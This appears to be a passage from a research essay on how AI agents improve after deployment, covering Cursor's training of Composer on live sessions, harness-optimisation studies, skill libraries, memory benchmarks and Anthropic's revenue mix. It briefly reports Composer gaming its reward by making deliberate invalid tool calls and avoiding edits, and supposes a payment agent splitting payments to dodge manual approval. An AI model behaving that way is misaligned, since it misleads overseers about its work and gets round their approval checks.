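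Developers can also replace much of the missing information by setting up a similar code base, writing their own tests and letting the model practise there. Cursor trained Composer 2, its coding model, largely in this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding has worked very well as a training method, but that the person who oversees the agent is the hardest thing to simulate. Tests run the same way in a simulation as in an office, but it is much harder to predict which of three working solutions a particular team will prefer. A developer that doesn't receive the outcome of real sessions therefore loses mostly information about human judgement, and relatively little about whether a program runs.

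### How Cursor trains on its users' sessions

Cursor has the records that the developer in the example lacked. In a conference talk on AI Engineer's website, a Cursor employee explained that a user's query goes to Cursor's back end, and the agent then decides which tools to call. Cursor offers models from several developers and has also trained its own series, Composer.

Cursor wouldn't say what its Composer model was based on when it released the first version in October 2025, and Willison (2025) noted that one of its researchers had avoided a direct question about whether the model was a fine-tuned open-weight model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* identifies the later model's base as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active at a time. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*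 reports that Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi.

Cursor trained Kimi further in two stages. It first continued pre-training on a large collection of text, mostly code. Then it used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks in the same harness that customers use, choosing tasks to match the most common kinds of real work. The main reward depended on the quality of the solution. Cursor also rewarded coding style and communication, and penalized habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished.

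This training may have given Kimi new abilities as well as making its existing skills more reliable. Cursor found that both the model's average score and its chance of at least one success in many attempts rose during Composer 2's training. If reinforcement learning mostly taught a model to choose the best of the solutions it could already produce, as some researchers think, the chance of at least one success should have stayed about the same. An operator's training can apparently teach a model to solve some problems it previously failed to solve, at least when the operator has as much computing power as Cursor.

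Jackson and colleagues describe a further step, in which Cursor trains Composer on live sessions. One cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor puts a version of the model into service.
2. The editor records how users respond to its work.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
4. The training program adjusts all of the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new version through its tests and, if it hasn't become noticeably worse, releases it to users.

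Because of this speed, nearly all the sessions come from the version being trained. Feedback on an older version's mistakes is less useful, since the current version may no longer make them.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in the code base 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, and they come from the kind of evidence that is missing in the invoice example. An outside developer could perhaps estimate the number of dissatisfied replies from API traffic, but only someone with access to the editor or the code can tell whether an edit is still there later.

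This evidence has a gap because the live-training results are for Composer 1.5, and Jackson and colleagues don't say what that model was built on. Cursor identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base of the later Composer 2. It very probably also trained the Kimi-based versions on live sessions, since the post describes the method as a continuing programme with more ambitious plans, but the post gives no measurements for those versions.

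Training on users' sessions can also teach a model bad habits. Cursor at first discarded any session with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. In an invented example where a success scores 1 and a failure −1, attempting a task with a 30 per cent chance of success scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of sessions with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

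Cursor could correct the problem, as OpenAI could in its sycophancy episode, because it saw the sessions and controlled the model. Moonshot had trained the model that Cursor started with, but it could not have corrected Composer because it had neither the sessions nor any say in which behaviour Cursor rewarded. These deployments are among the most closely watched in the industry, but their transcripts don't reach Moonshot's training unless Cursor sends them.

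Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. A version trained on one company's sessions could learn things that no other model has learned. The team also expects agents to work for hours without a reply from the user. Feedback would then be less frequent but easier to interpret, because users would be judging finished work.

### From Composer to Grok

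Cursor's records have since helped train a much broader model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the company and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on a mixture that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data. That total covers existing software as well as sessions between programmers and agents, so the sessions alone may be much smaller. The disclosure is still unusually specific, since OpenAI and Anthropic give no figure for the user data in their training sets.

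The announcement doesn't specify which models were used in those sessions. Cursor's customers could choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, whose terms commonly forbid using their output to train a competitor. Cursor may not have broken those terms, because it could leave out the other models' output and still learn a good deal from what the programmers asked for, which changes they kept and how they fixed the rest.

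Even a company that controls the whole process can train on data it didn't mean to include. Cursor found that an earlier snapshot of its code base had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on a benchmark that Cursor had built partly from that code.

Cursor's dependence on Kimi was temporary. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor was training a model from scratch, using 10 to 20 times as much computing power as before. A company can therefore build a product on another developer's weights, collect sessions from its users, and later train its own model on those sessions. The developer of the original weights receives none of them.

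### Restrictions on third-party harnesses in 2026

If outside harnesses keep the best training signals from developers, developers have a reason to restrict those harnesses. Anthropic restricted them in 2026 and cited missing data as one reason, but it did not connect the missing data to training.

The dispute concerned people who paid a flat monthly price for Claude and used it through other companies' agents. One of these agents, OpenCode, identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. In January Anthropic blocked this. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the outside tools produced unusual traffic without the usual *telemetry*, the automatic reports a program sends its maker about how it is running (PiunikaWeb, 2026). He said this made it harder for Anthropic to fix bugs, set usage limits and help customers. VentureBeat adds that users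 tended to blame the model when an outside tool failed.

Many programmers suspected that the real reason was money. A subscription cost up to $200 a month, and one user estimated that a month of heavy use would have cost more than $1,000 through the API. An agent that works all night uses far more computing power than a person typing questions. Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic's later statements gave more support to the financial one.

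In February Anthropic changed its documentation to bar customers from using their subscription logins in any other product. It then assured them that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. In early April it stopped letting subscriptions cover outside agents such as OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant that can run around the clock. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reports that Anthropic cited unsustainable demand. People could still connect these tools to Claude if they paid by usage, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains.

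Anthropic then tried to soften the rule. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported in May that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents. The credit was due to start in June, but 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended the plan within about two hours of announcing that it had begun. The company told customers it was working on another way to let them use agents with their subscriptions.

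Anthropic does not say in any of these reports that it wanted the sessions for training. *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients*, a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, argues that Claude Code gives the company valuable data, including transcripts and patterns in what users accept or reject, so it makes sense for Anthropic to lose money on subscribers who use its own tool but not on those who use somebody else's. The argument is plausible because Anthropic does train on consumers' coding sessions if they agree, but it is still a commentator's inference about the company's motives.

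Anthropic could have ended up with more training data or less. Subscribers who switched from OpenCode to Claude Code and allowed training gave Anthropic a fuller record than before, while those who kept OpenCode and paid through the API moved to business terms, under which Anthropic doesn't train by default. Sending so many heavy users towards the API would have been an odd choice if the main aim had been to collect transcripts.

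OpenAI responded to the January block by welcoming the customers it affected. OpenCode soon let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions through Codex, and OpenAI publicly supported the use of outside tools. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept sessions in which another company ran the harness, at least while it was trying to win programmers from Anthropic.

In the same week as the January block, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude in Cursor. VentureBeat's sources described this as a separate decision based on Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models.

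The same concern became more pressing when SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, bought Cursor's parent company. Shah and Kalia of Reuters report that the $60 billion deal closed in August. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final date. It also refused to provide future models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It doesn't mention telemetry or training data.

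The research firm IDC (2026) still thought training data was an important part of the risk. Cursor produces many model outputs within well-organised tasks, and these could be valuable for training Grok. The worry is that a competitor might learn from OpenAI's model, which is a different problem from OpenAI failing to learn from its own customers. Both problems arise because the company that runs the harness has the complete session.

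Losing direct access to OpenAI's models probably had little practical effect on Cursor. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent, according to Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX*, and Anthropic responded by adding computing capacity for Claude on Cursor. Programmers can still use OpenAI's models there by connecting their own API accounts or installing the Codex extension. Cursor's harness still runs the session when they use an API account, but the extension runs OpenAI's own agent, so OpenAI is better placed to see which edits they keep.

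## What a deployed system can gain while its weights stay fixed

A company can improve an agent without changing the weights the developer released, for example by giving it a search tool, rewriting its instructions or letting it save notes. Such an improvement is a *deployment-time gain*. Cursor's training of Composer on live sessions doesn't count, because it changed the weights.

Deployment-time gains come in three kinds:

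1. *Elicitation* makes success more frequent on tasks the system could already do some of the time.
2. *Expansion* brings new tasks within reach.
3. *Accumulation* stores gains, for example as notes, skills or code, so that later sessions can build on them.

A single gain can be of more than one kind. When the supplier-payment agent saves a note that a supplier lists prices before tax, the gain is accumulation. It is also elicitation, because the agent would probably have worked this out some of the time without the note. A saved script that reads a file format the agent could never open before would be both accumulation and expansion.

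Expansion and accumulation make it harder to predict the limit of what a deployment can do. If harnesses only elicited abilities the model already had, the weights would set that limit, and a developer could estimate it before release by having the model try each task many times.

### Measuring what is within reach

To tell elicitation from expansion, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose they run an agent n times on a task and it succeeds c times. If they then pick k of those runs at random, the chance of picking only failures is the number of ways to choose k failures divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate is

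pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 10 runs, 2 successes and k = 3, there are C(8, 3) = 56 ways to pick three failures and C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick any three runs, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent. At k = 1 the formula gives c/n, the ordinary success rate. Researchers average the result over all the tasks in a test.

The table uses invented numbers for a test of 100 tasks. One new harness makes the agent six times as reliable on the tasks it could already solve, and the other lets it solve ten more tasks without making it more reliable.

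| Harness | Tasks it can ever solve | Success rate on each of those | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| More reliable | 50 | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Wider reach | 60 | 10% | 6% | 60% |

A benchmark that reports only pass@1 would make the more reliable harness look like an enormous advance and the wider one look like noise.

Whether a task is "within reach" depends on the number of attempts. An agent that fails 128 times in a row might still have a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt, since an agent with that chance would fail every time in about one of every 13 sets of 128 attempts. A high pass@64 is also little help to a user who can't tell which of the 64 answers is right.

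### Elicitation and expansion in optimised harnesses

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used pass@k to examine automatically optimised harnesses. On each benchmark they compared a model in its original harness, the same model in an optimised harness, and a stronger reference system, which kept the original harness but used a larger model or let the same model reason for longer. The search that produced the optimised harnesses ran for 20 rounds, and Claude Opus 5 proposed up to two new versions in each. The researchers picked harnesses by their scores on validation tasks, then ran every system 64 or 128 times on separate test tasks.

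In three of the benchmarks, the model classifies a fixed text. It diagnoses an illness from a description of symptoms (Symptom2Disease), chooses the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench), or names the chemicals that react to form a given product (USPTO). The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the reference was the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Original harness | Optimised harness | Larger model, original harness |
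|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO | 64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the optimised harness gained 25 points with one attempt per case but only 3 with 64 attempts. It beat the larger model by 16 points on a single attempt, but the larger model was ahead once each system had 11 attempts. The original harness solved 53 of the 100 test cases at least once. The optimised one solved 49 of those, lost 4 and added 7 others. Most of the gain was elicitation, since 21 of the 25 points came from the 49 cases that the original harness could already solve. For a law firm that asks each question once, the 25-point gain would still be a very large improvement.

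In the other two benchmarks, the agent acts and observes the results. HotpotQA questions require combining several passages, which the agent has to find by searching. Kim and colleagues ran 300 of these questions on Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3-32B as the reference. In AppWorld, the agent does chores in simulated phone apps. They ran 168 tasks on GPT-OSS-120B, with the same model at a higher reasoning setting as the reference.

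One HotpotQA question shows how a harness can expand what a model can do. The answer depended on a passage about the film producer George Litto. The original harness used its second search to repeat the question and never found the passage in 128 runs. The optimised harness instead searched for what it had identified in the first search. It found the passage in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. The model could already understand the passage but lacked access to it under the original harness. The question was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

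On the hard subsets of HotpotQA and AppWorld, however, no selected harness beat the stronger reference at any number of attempts. In HotpotQA's hard group, the original system solved 70.7 per cent of questions at least once in 128 attempts, the selected harnesses solved 70.7 to 73.2 per cent, and the larger model solved 78.0 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a group of 41 questions, which would mean the larger model solved only two or three more than the selected harnesses. Stronger evidence comes from one search in which all 40 harnesses stayed below the larger model on these questions. When the researchers repeated the search with more hard questions in the practice set, the agent's single-attempt score rose from 56.9 to 59.3 per cent, but it solved no more of the hard questions within 128 attempts.

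AppWorld's hard tasks showed more expansion. The original system solved 82.5 per cent of them at least once, and the selected harnesses solved between 88.9 and 92.1 per cent, at best matching the reference. In a further HotpotQA test, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised harness solved 89.0 per cent of all questions within 128 attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness solved 85.3 per cent. A better harness can therefore let a small model solve more questions than a model several times its size, at least on a mixture of easy and hard questions. It seems to do this mainly where the agent can retrieve information that the old harness failed to fetch.

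Optimised harnesses can also perform poorly on new datasets. Optimisation had led the text-classification harness to allow several labels for one case, which suits criminal charges. On banking questions that each need exactly one label, it gave two labels to the customer message "I need a new card and I live in the United States", and the checker marked the answer wrong. On three new datasets, the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower with the optimised harness than with the original.

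### How a program improves a harness

The search method in these experiments comes from *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent writes each new harness and can first search a folder containing the code, scores and full transcripts of every earlier version. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. A test program then scores the new harness on practice tasks and adds the results to the folder. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours.

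Transcripts were the most useful material for a coding agent improving a harness. In a text-classification test, the median harness scored 34.6 per cent when the agent saw only earlier code and scores, 34.9 per cent when it also had written summaries, and 50.0 per cent when it had the raw transcripts. Someone who holds a deployment's transcripts is therefore much better placed to improve its harness than someone who has only usage statistics.

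Lee and colleagues reported gains in three areas. On text classification, their best harness reached 48.6 per cent, 7.7 points above the best earlier system, while giving the model less than a quarter as much text to read. For olympiad-level mathematics, the search produced a method of looking up similar solved problems that raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Ordinary keyword search alone gave a gain of 3.4 points, so the new method added only 1.3. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4 per cent with the new harness, compared with 74.7 per cent with the hand-built one the search started from. The search was run on the same 89 tasks, so this small advantage is weak evidence that the new harness would do better on others.

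In Meta-Harness a strong outside agent can rewrite the harness of a weaker one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had each model improve its own. Their loop has three stages:

1. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks, and an automatic checker marks the results. The system groups the failures by what the checker rejected and what the agent had done to cause it.
2. The same model, running in its current harness, proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group of failures.
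3. The system tests every edit on the practice tasks and on a second set whose transcripts the model never sees. It keeps an edit only if the score rises on at least one set and falls on neither, then merges the edits it has kept and starts again.

The researchers tried this with three open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Scores improved for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. GLM-5 had both the largest gain, from 44.4 to 85.0 per cent on AppWorld, and the smallest, from 52.0 to 55.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

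Many of the edits resembled advice a manager might give a new employee. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore for too long, so its new harness included an instruction to create the required output file early and interrupted it after 50 tool calls. Qwen3.5 had once responded to a series of editing errors by deleting the file it was supposed to produce, so its new harness followed tool errors with a reminder to produce the missing file. The models could already write files, so such edits look more like elicitation than expansion, though the researchers didn't measure pass@k over many attempts.

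The scores on the second set of tasks are not fully independent, because the loop discarded any edit that lowered them. The scores could therefore hardly have fallen, and an edit that helped by luck would have survived. The set was also small. MiniMax's rise from 40.5 to 61.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench was an increase from 17 to 26 successes in 42 attempts. Each agent also started with a deliberately minimal harness, so some of the gain may only have come from adding what a competent engineer would have included from the start.

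### The comparison with simply trying again

An automatic search for a better harness runs each task many times, and an agent that gets many tries will do better even if its harness stays the same. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared harness evolution with repeated attempts using an unchanged harness, allowing each five attempts per task. They tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using an evolution method related to Meta-Harness.

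When the agents had no tests to check their work, a single attempt in the original harness scored 68.2 per cent on average. Making five separate attempts and letting the model pick the best scored 72.3 per cent, while evolving the harness scored 67.4 per cent. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent after evolution. When tests were available, five separate attempts scored 82.0 per cent and the evolved harness 69.7 per cent. The researchers then evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version, and tested it on 34 new tasks. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after evolution.

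This is good evidence that some published gains come from retries and from fitting the harness to the test. It doesn't settle whether the same is true for other kinds of work. Wang and colleagues point out that a simple harness is already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, so there is little to improve by evolving it.

Tasks with many interacting constraints leave more room for improvement. In *HGM-Dual*, Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for planning trips and filling shopping carts. The share of fully correct travel plans rose from 25.0 to 64.4 per cent, and the share of fully correct carts rose from 50.8 to 66.7 per cent. Part of the improvement came from giving the editing agent a record of what each earlier edit had changed and whether it had helped. In an older method's search on the shopping task, 41.8 per cent of edits repeated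 one already tried.

Some systems now adjust the harness for each task. *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on a set of software bugs from 50.7 to 64.0 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 70.7 to 88.0 per cent. The weights of Claude and Gemini stayed fixed, but the adjustments came from a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to write them. The system's gains therefore came partly from training, though the developers of Claude and Gemini were not involved in it.

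### Harness changes compared with model changes

The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows a rough comparison because it includes results for the same models and harnesses in different combinations. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), examined 20 models with results in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 59.4 per cent in Google's own command-line tool and 80.2 per cent in the TongAgents harness.

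Newer models made a larger difference. With the same harness, Terminus 2, GPT-5 scored 35.2 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7 per cent. A company using GPT-5 would probably have gained less from a much better harness than from switching to a newer model.

These results come from a leaderboard, not a controlled experiment. Teams used different settings and budgets, and some tuned their harnesses to the test. Claude Opus 4.6's best result in the survey, 76.4 per cent, came with Meta-Harness, whose search used the same tasks it was scored on. The gap between the best and worst harnesses probably overstates what an ordinary company would gain by switching.

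A more elaborate harness isn't necessarily better. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent in a harness of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6 per cent in the far larger OpenHands. The survey's figures for this benchmark also suggest that harnesses matter less as models improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 20 points across harnesses, while those of Opus 4 and 4.5 varied by less than 5. On Terminal-Bench, however, the scores of quite recent models still varied widely.

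Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, ran a more controlled comparison. They asked 11 Qwen models to turn written planning problems into programs that compute the best answer. In one condition, the model wrote the program once, and in the other, it could run its code, read the errors and revise. This loop raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 46.5 to 65.2 per cent, about the same as a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family scored without it. The larger model also improved with the loop, to 71.2 per cent, but the smallest scored almost nothing either way, as a harness can't elicit a skill the model doesn't have.

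### Stored lessons and skill libraries

Improving a harness usually ends when the search does. An agent that accumulates keeps changing what it starts the next job with. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, describes the process with a simple formula. If θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything stored outside them and e for new experience, then an agent with fixed weights learns by the update

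(θ, s, e) → (θ, s′)

The weights stay the same, and only the stored material changes. This may be lessons from past mistakes, records of finished cases, or *skills*. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples, that the harness loads when it is relevant to a task. Because a skill is a set of files, people can copy it to another company's agent or use it with a different model.

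Good skills improve performance substantially. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills written or chosen by people on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and harness. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models already learn more of the methods needed for mathematics during training. The average gain may be smaller for everyday work, since the researchers had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

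In the same benchmark, Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills for a task and then solve it using only those. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than they did with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, or spent effort on writing them that it needed for the task, and sometimes it confidently wrote skills that were wrong. But the agents wrote the skills before attempting the task, so they had no experience to record. The experiment tests whether a model benefits from writing down what it already believes. It doesn't test what an agent might learn from a month of work.

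*FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment management, similarly found that the skills agents wrote usually didn't help. Its agents had 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem. The benchmark also didn't test whether skills would become useful if an agent kept and corrected them over many tasks. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), by contrast, agents did better with self-created skills than with none, and better still with skills written by people, on a benchmark built around tasks that need skills.

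Adding skills to a library can also cause failures. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work in which agents with larger libraries failed because they picked the wrong skill. According to *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents also use skills in the wrong context or follow them too rigidly when a task needs a fresh approach. These failures matter for shared collections, which have grown very large. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million publicly shared skills, but that count doesn't measure how many of them make an agent better.

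### Improvement over successive tasks

To find out whether an agent learns from its work, researchers have to separate the effect of its memory from everything else that changes over time. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends running two copies on matched tasks. One keeps its stored experience and the other starts fresh each time, so that the contribution of memory is

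ΔP = P(memory kept) − P(memory reset)

Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent over 100 tasks, while a copy without memory rises from 40 to 55 per cent on the same tasks. Most of the improvement then came from the later tasks being easier, and memory contributed 5 points by the end. *PAST-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for agents that keep experience between sessions, applies the same reasoning to skills and notes, because an agent can save many of them without using them well.

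*Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic sequences of work. Professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments, or levels, from the same job. Later levels build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness with fixed weights, and the agents kept their stored notes and skills from task to task. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7 per cent of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 23.3 per cent of tasks.

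That score sounds worse than it is, because an agent that fails the first level also loses the other four. An agent that passed 76 per cent of the levels it reached would clear about 47 per cent of all levels and complete about 25 per cent of the tasks, which is close to the actual result. The score therefore doesn't show whether the agent learned. When agents got feedback on a failed submission and could try once more, they cleared a median of 5.3 percentage points more levels. This gain measures the value of feedback and a second chance, not of memory.

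Memory can also make an agent faster without making it more capable. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) describes a helper program that predicts an agent's next step so that the system can prepare for it. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the helper was right about 40 per cent of the time with memory of earlier tasks and about 16 per cent without it. Its accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off.

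Other experiments found that memory helped little or did damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a benchmark with a hidden pattern that a system could discover only by remembering earlier tasks. Purpose-built memory systems didn't reliably help, and several did worse than leaving the recent history in the model's input. In another study, a language model repeatedly rewrote and condensed an agent's notes. The notes were useful at first, then less so, and eventually the agent did worse than one with no memory. The decline came from the accumulated rewriting rather than any single bad note.

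The most impressive positive result comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested agents on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules by playing. Each agent had 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could also keep and revise a memory, and 77.5 when it could write its own skills and tools as well. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions. The agents wrote small programs that compared successive screens or marked routes they had explored. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100 once it could write such tools.

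This resembles the cycle of generating, selecting and building on ideas that Byrnes thought earlier models lacked. But the experiment adapted the harness to each game separately and didn't test whether tools from one game helped in the next. Switching to a newer model could also have achieved as much, since the developers of the harness with memory reported perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.

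Together, the experiments suggest that accumulation works best when the agent gets quick, reliable feedback from its environment on whether an idea worked, as it does after every move in a game. Without such feedback, an agent that reviews its own notes may preserve its mistakes along with its discoveries, as GPT-5.4 seems to have done when it revised its harness without tests.

### From benchmarks to working deployments

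All these measurements come from benchmarks. The shared skill collections come from real use, but counting files doesn't measure a gain. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't isolate a deployment-time gain either, because the agents received further-trained weights during the attempt.

A working deployment could do better or worse than the benchmarks suggest. Offices repeat the same tasks far more often than most benchmarks do, so a saved note has more chances to be useful. An agent can also ask a colleague, or a person can correct its notes. But benchmarks check results against a known right answer, while the supplier-payment agent may have no feedback except that nobody complained. It could then treat splitting payments to avoid manual approval as a success and save the method in its notes.

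An operator could measure the effect of memory on its own work by starting a random half of the agent's sessions with an empty memory, while keeping the model and the rest of the harness unchanged. With 1,000 sessions in each group and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 percentage points, so the operator could reliably detect a gain of 7 points but might easily miss one of 3.

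## How much capability growth happens out of the developer's sight

An operator can run that test on its own agent, but measuring the whole industry would require running it at thousands of operators, including many whose transcripts no developer receives. Existing traffic studies measure how much people use models but not whether their agents improve, while benchmark experiments measure improvement on tasks that may differ greatly from ordinary work. Any figure for the share of growth in invisible deployments is therefore an estimate based on how much use is invisible and whether that use produces more improvement than the rest.

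"Growth" here means only gains made during deployment, such as those from a better harness. A newer model can add more than a better harness does, as it did on Terminal-Bench, so deployments the developer can't see account for a smaller share of all AI progress than of deployment-time gains.

### Anthropic's revenue by type of use

Anthropic broke down its revenue in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to list its shares on Nasdaq. The company took in $16.286 billion from metered use and subscriptions in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80 per cent of the total.

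In June, City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* had also put the share from business products at around 80 per cent, without naming a source. The two figures measure different things, because a company can buy monthly subscriptions for its staff and an individual programmer can pay by usage through the API. The usage-based share is the better guide to what reaches training, since most usage-based sales presumably come from the API, where Anthropic doesn't train by default. If all of them come from the API, and no customer has opted in to training, four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from invisible deployments, even without counting business subscriptions.

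Much of this money reaches Anthropic through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supplied 48 per cent of first-half revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) puts the share at more than 40 per cent, citing an amended filing that added the third quarter. This share overlaps with the usage-based 80 per cent, so the two can't be added together. Strauss and O'Reilly also criticise Anthropic for not disclosing its revenue from each marketplace, so outsiders can't work out how much of the traffic each cloud company handles.

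*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them agreed to let Anthropic train on its transcripts, the visible share of revenue could immediately rise by about 5 percentage points.

### From revenue to use

Revenue is a poor measure of use because subscribers pay a flat price. The programmer who paid $200 for a month of heavy use that would have cost more than $1,000 through the API got at least five times as many tokens per dollar as an API customer, while a subscriber who opens Claude twice a month gets far fewer.

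The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that the developer sees none of the transcripts behind the 80 per cent of revenue that is usage-based, and that the other 20 per cent comes from subscriptions. The remaining assumptions are invented. The last column allows for business subscriptions and for consumers who opt out of training.

| Tokens per subscription dollar, compared with the API | Invisible share of paid use if Anthropic may train on all subscription use | Invisible share if it may train on half |
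|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 90% |
| Twice as many | 67% | 83% |
| Five times as many | 44% | 72% |

An average of five is probably too high, because typical subscribers would have to use as much as one of the heaviest. Anthropic also probably isn't allowed to train on all subscription use, because businesses buy subscriptions too. So most of Anthropic's paid use probably never reaches its training. Counting people on the free plan would lower the share of use that doesn't reach training, but we can't estimate by how much from revenue, because they pay nothing.

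Some of the paid traffic shouldn't count as ordinary deployment. Fried reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its policies or terms. Some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from people using distillation to train other models. If all of the rule-breaking customers' revenue was usage-based, excluding it would lower the 80 per cent figure only to about 79.

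Anthropic's revenue split is a bad guide to the rest of the industry. OpenAI and Google have much larger consumer chat services and train on those chats by default, so their invisible share is probably lower than Anthropic's, but the split can't show by how much.

### The OpenRouter study

Counting tokens avoids some of these problems. OpenRouter, which dropped three providers after the Dragos test, forwards its customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. In *State of AI*, researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025).

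The researchers had metadata for each request, such as the time, the model, the number of tokens, the company running the model and whether the model called a tool, but they didn't read the prompts or answers. They added up the input and output tokens for each week, mostly for the 13 months to the end of November 2025.

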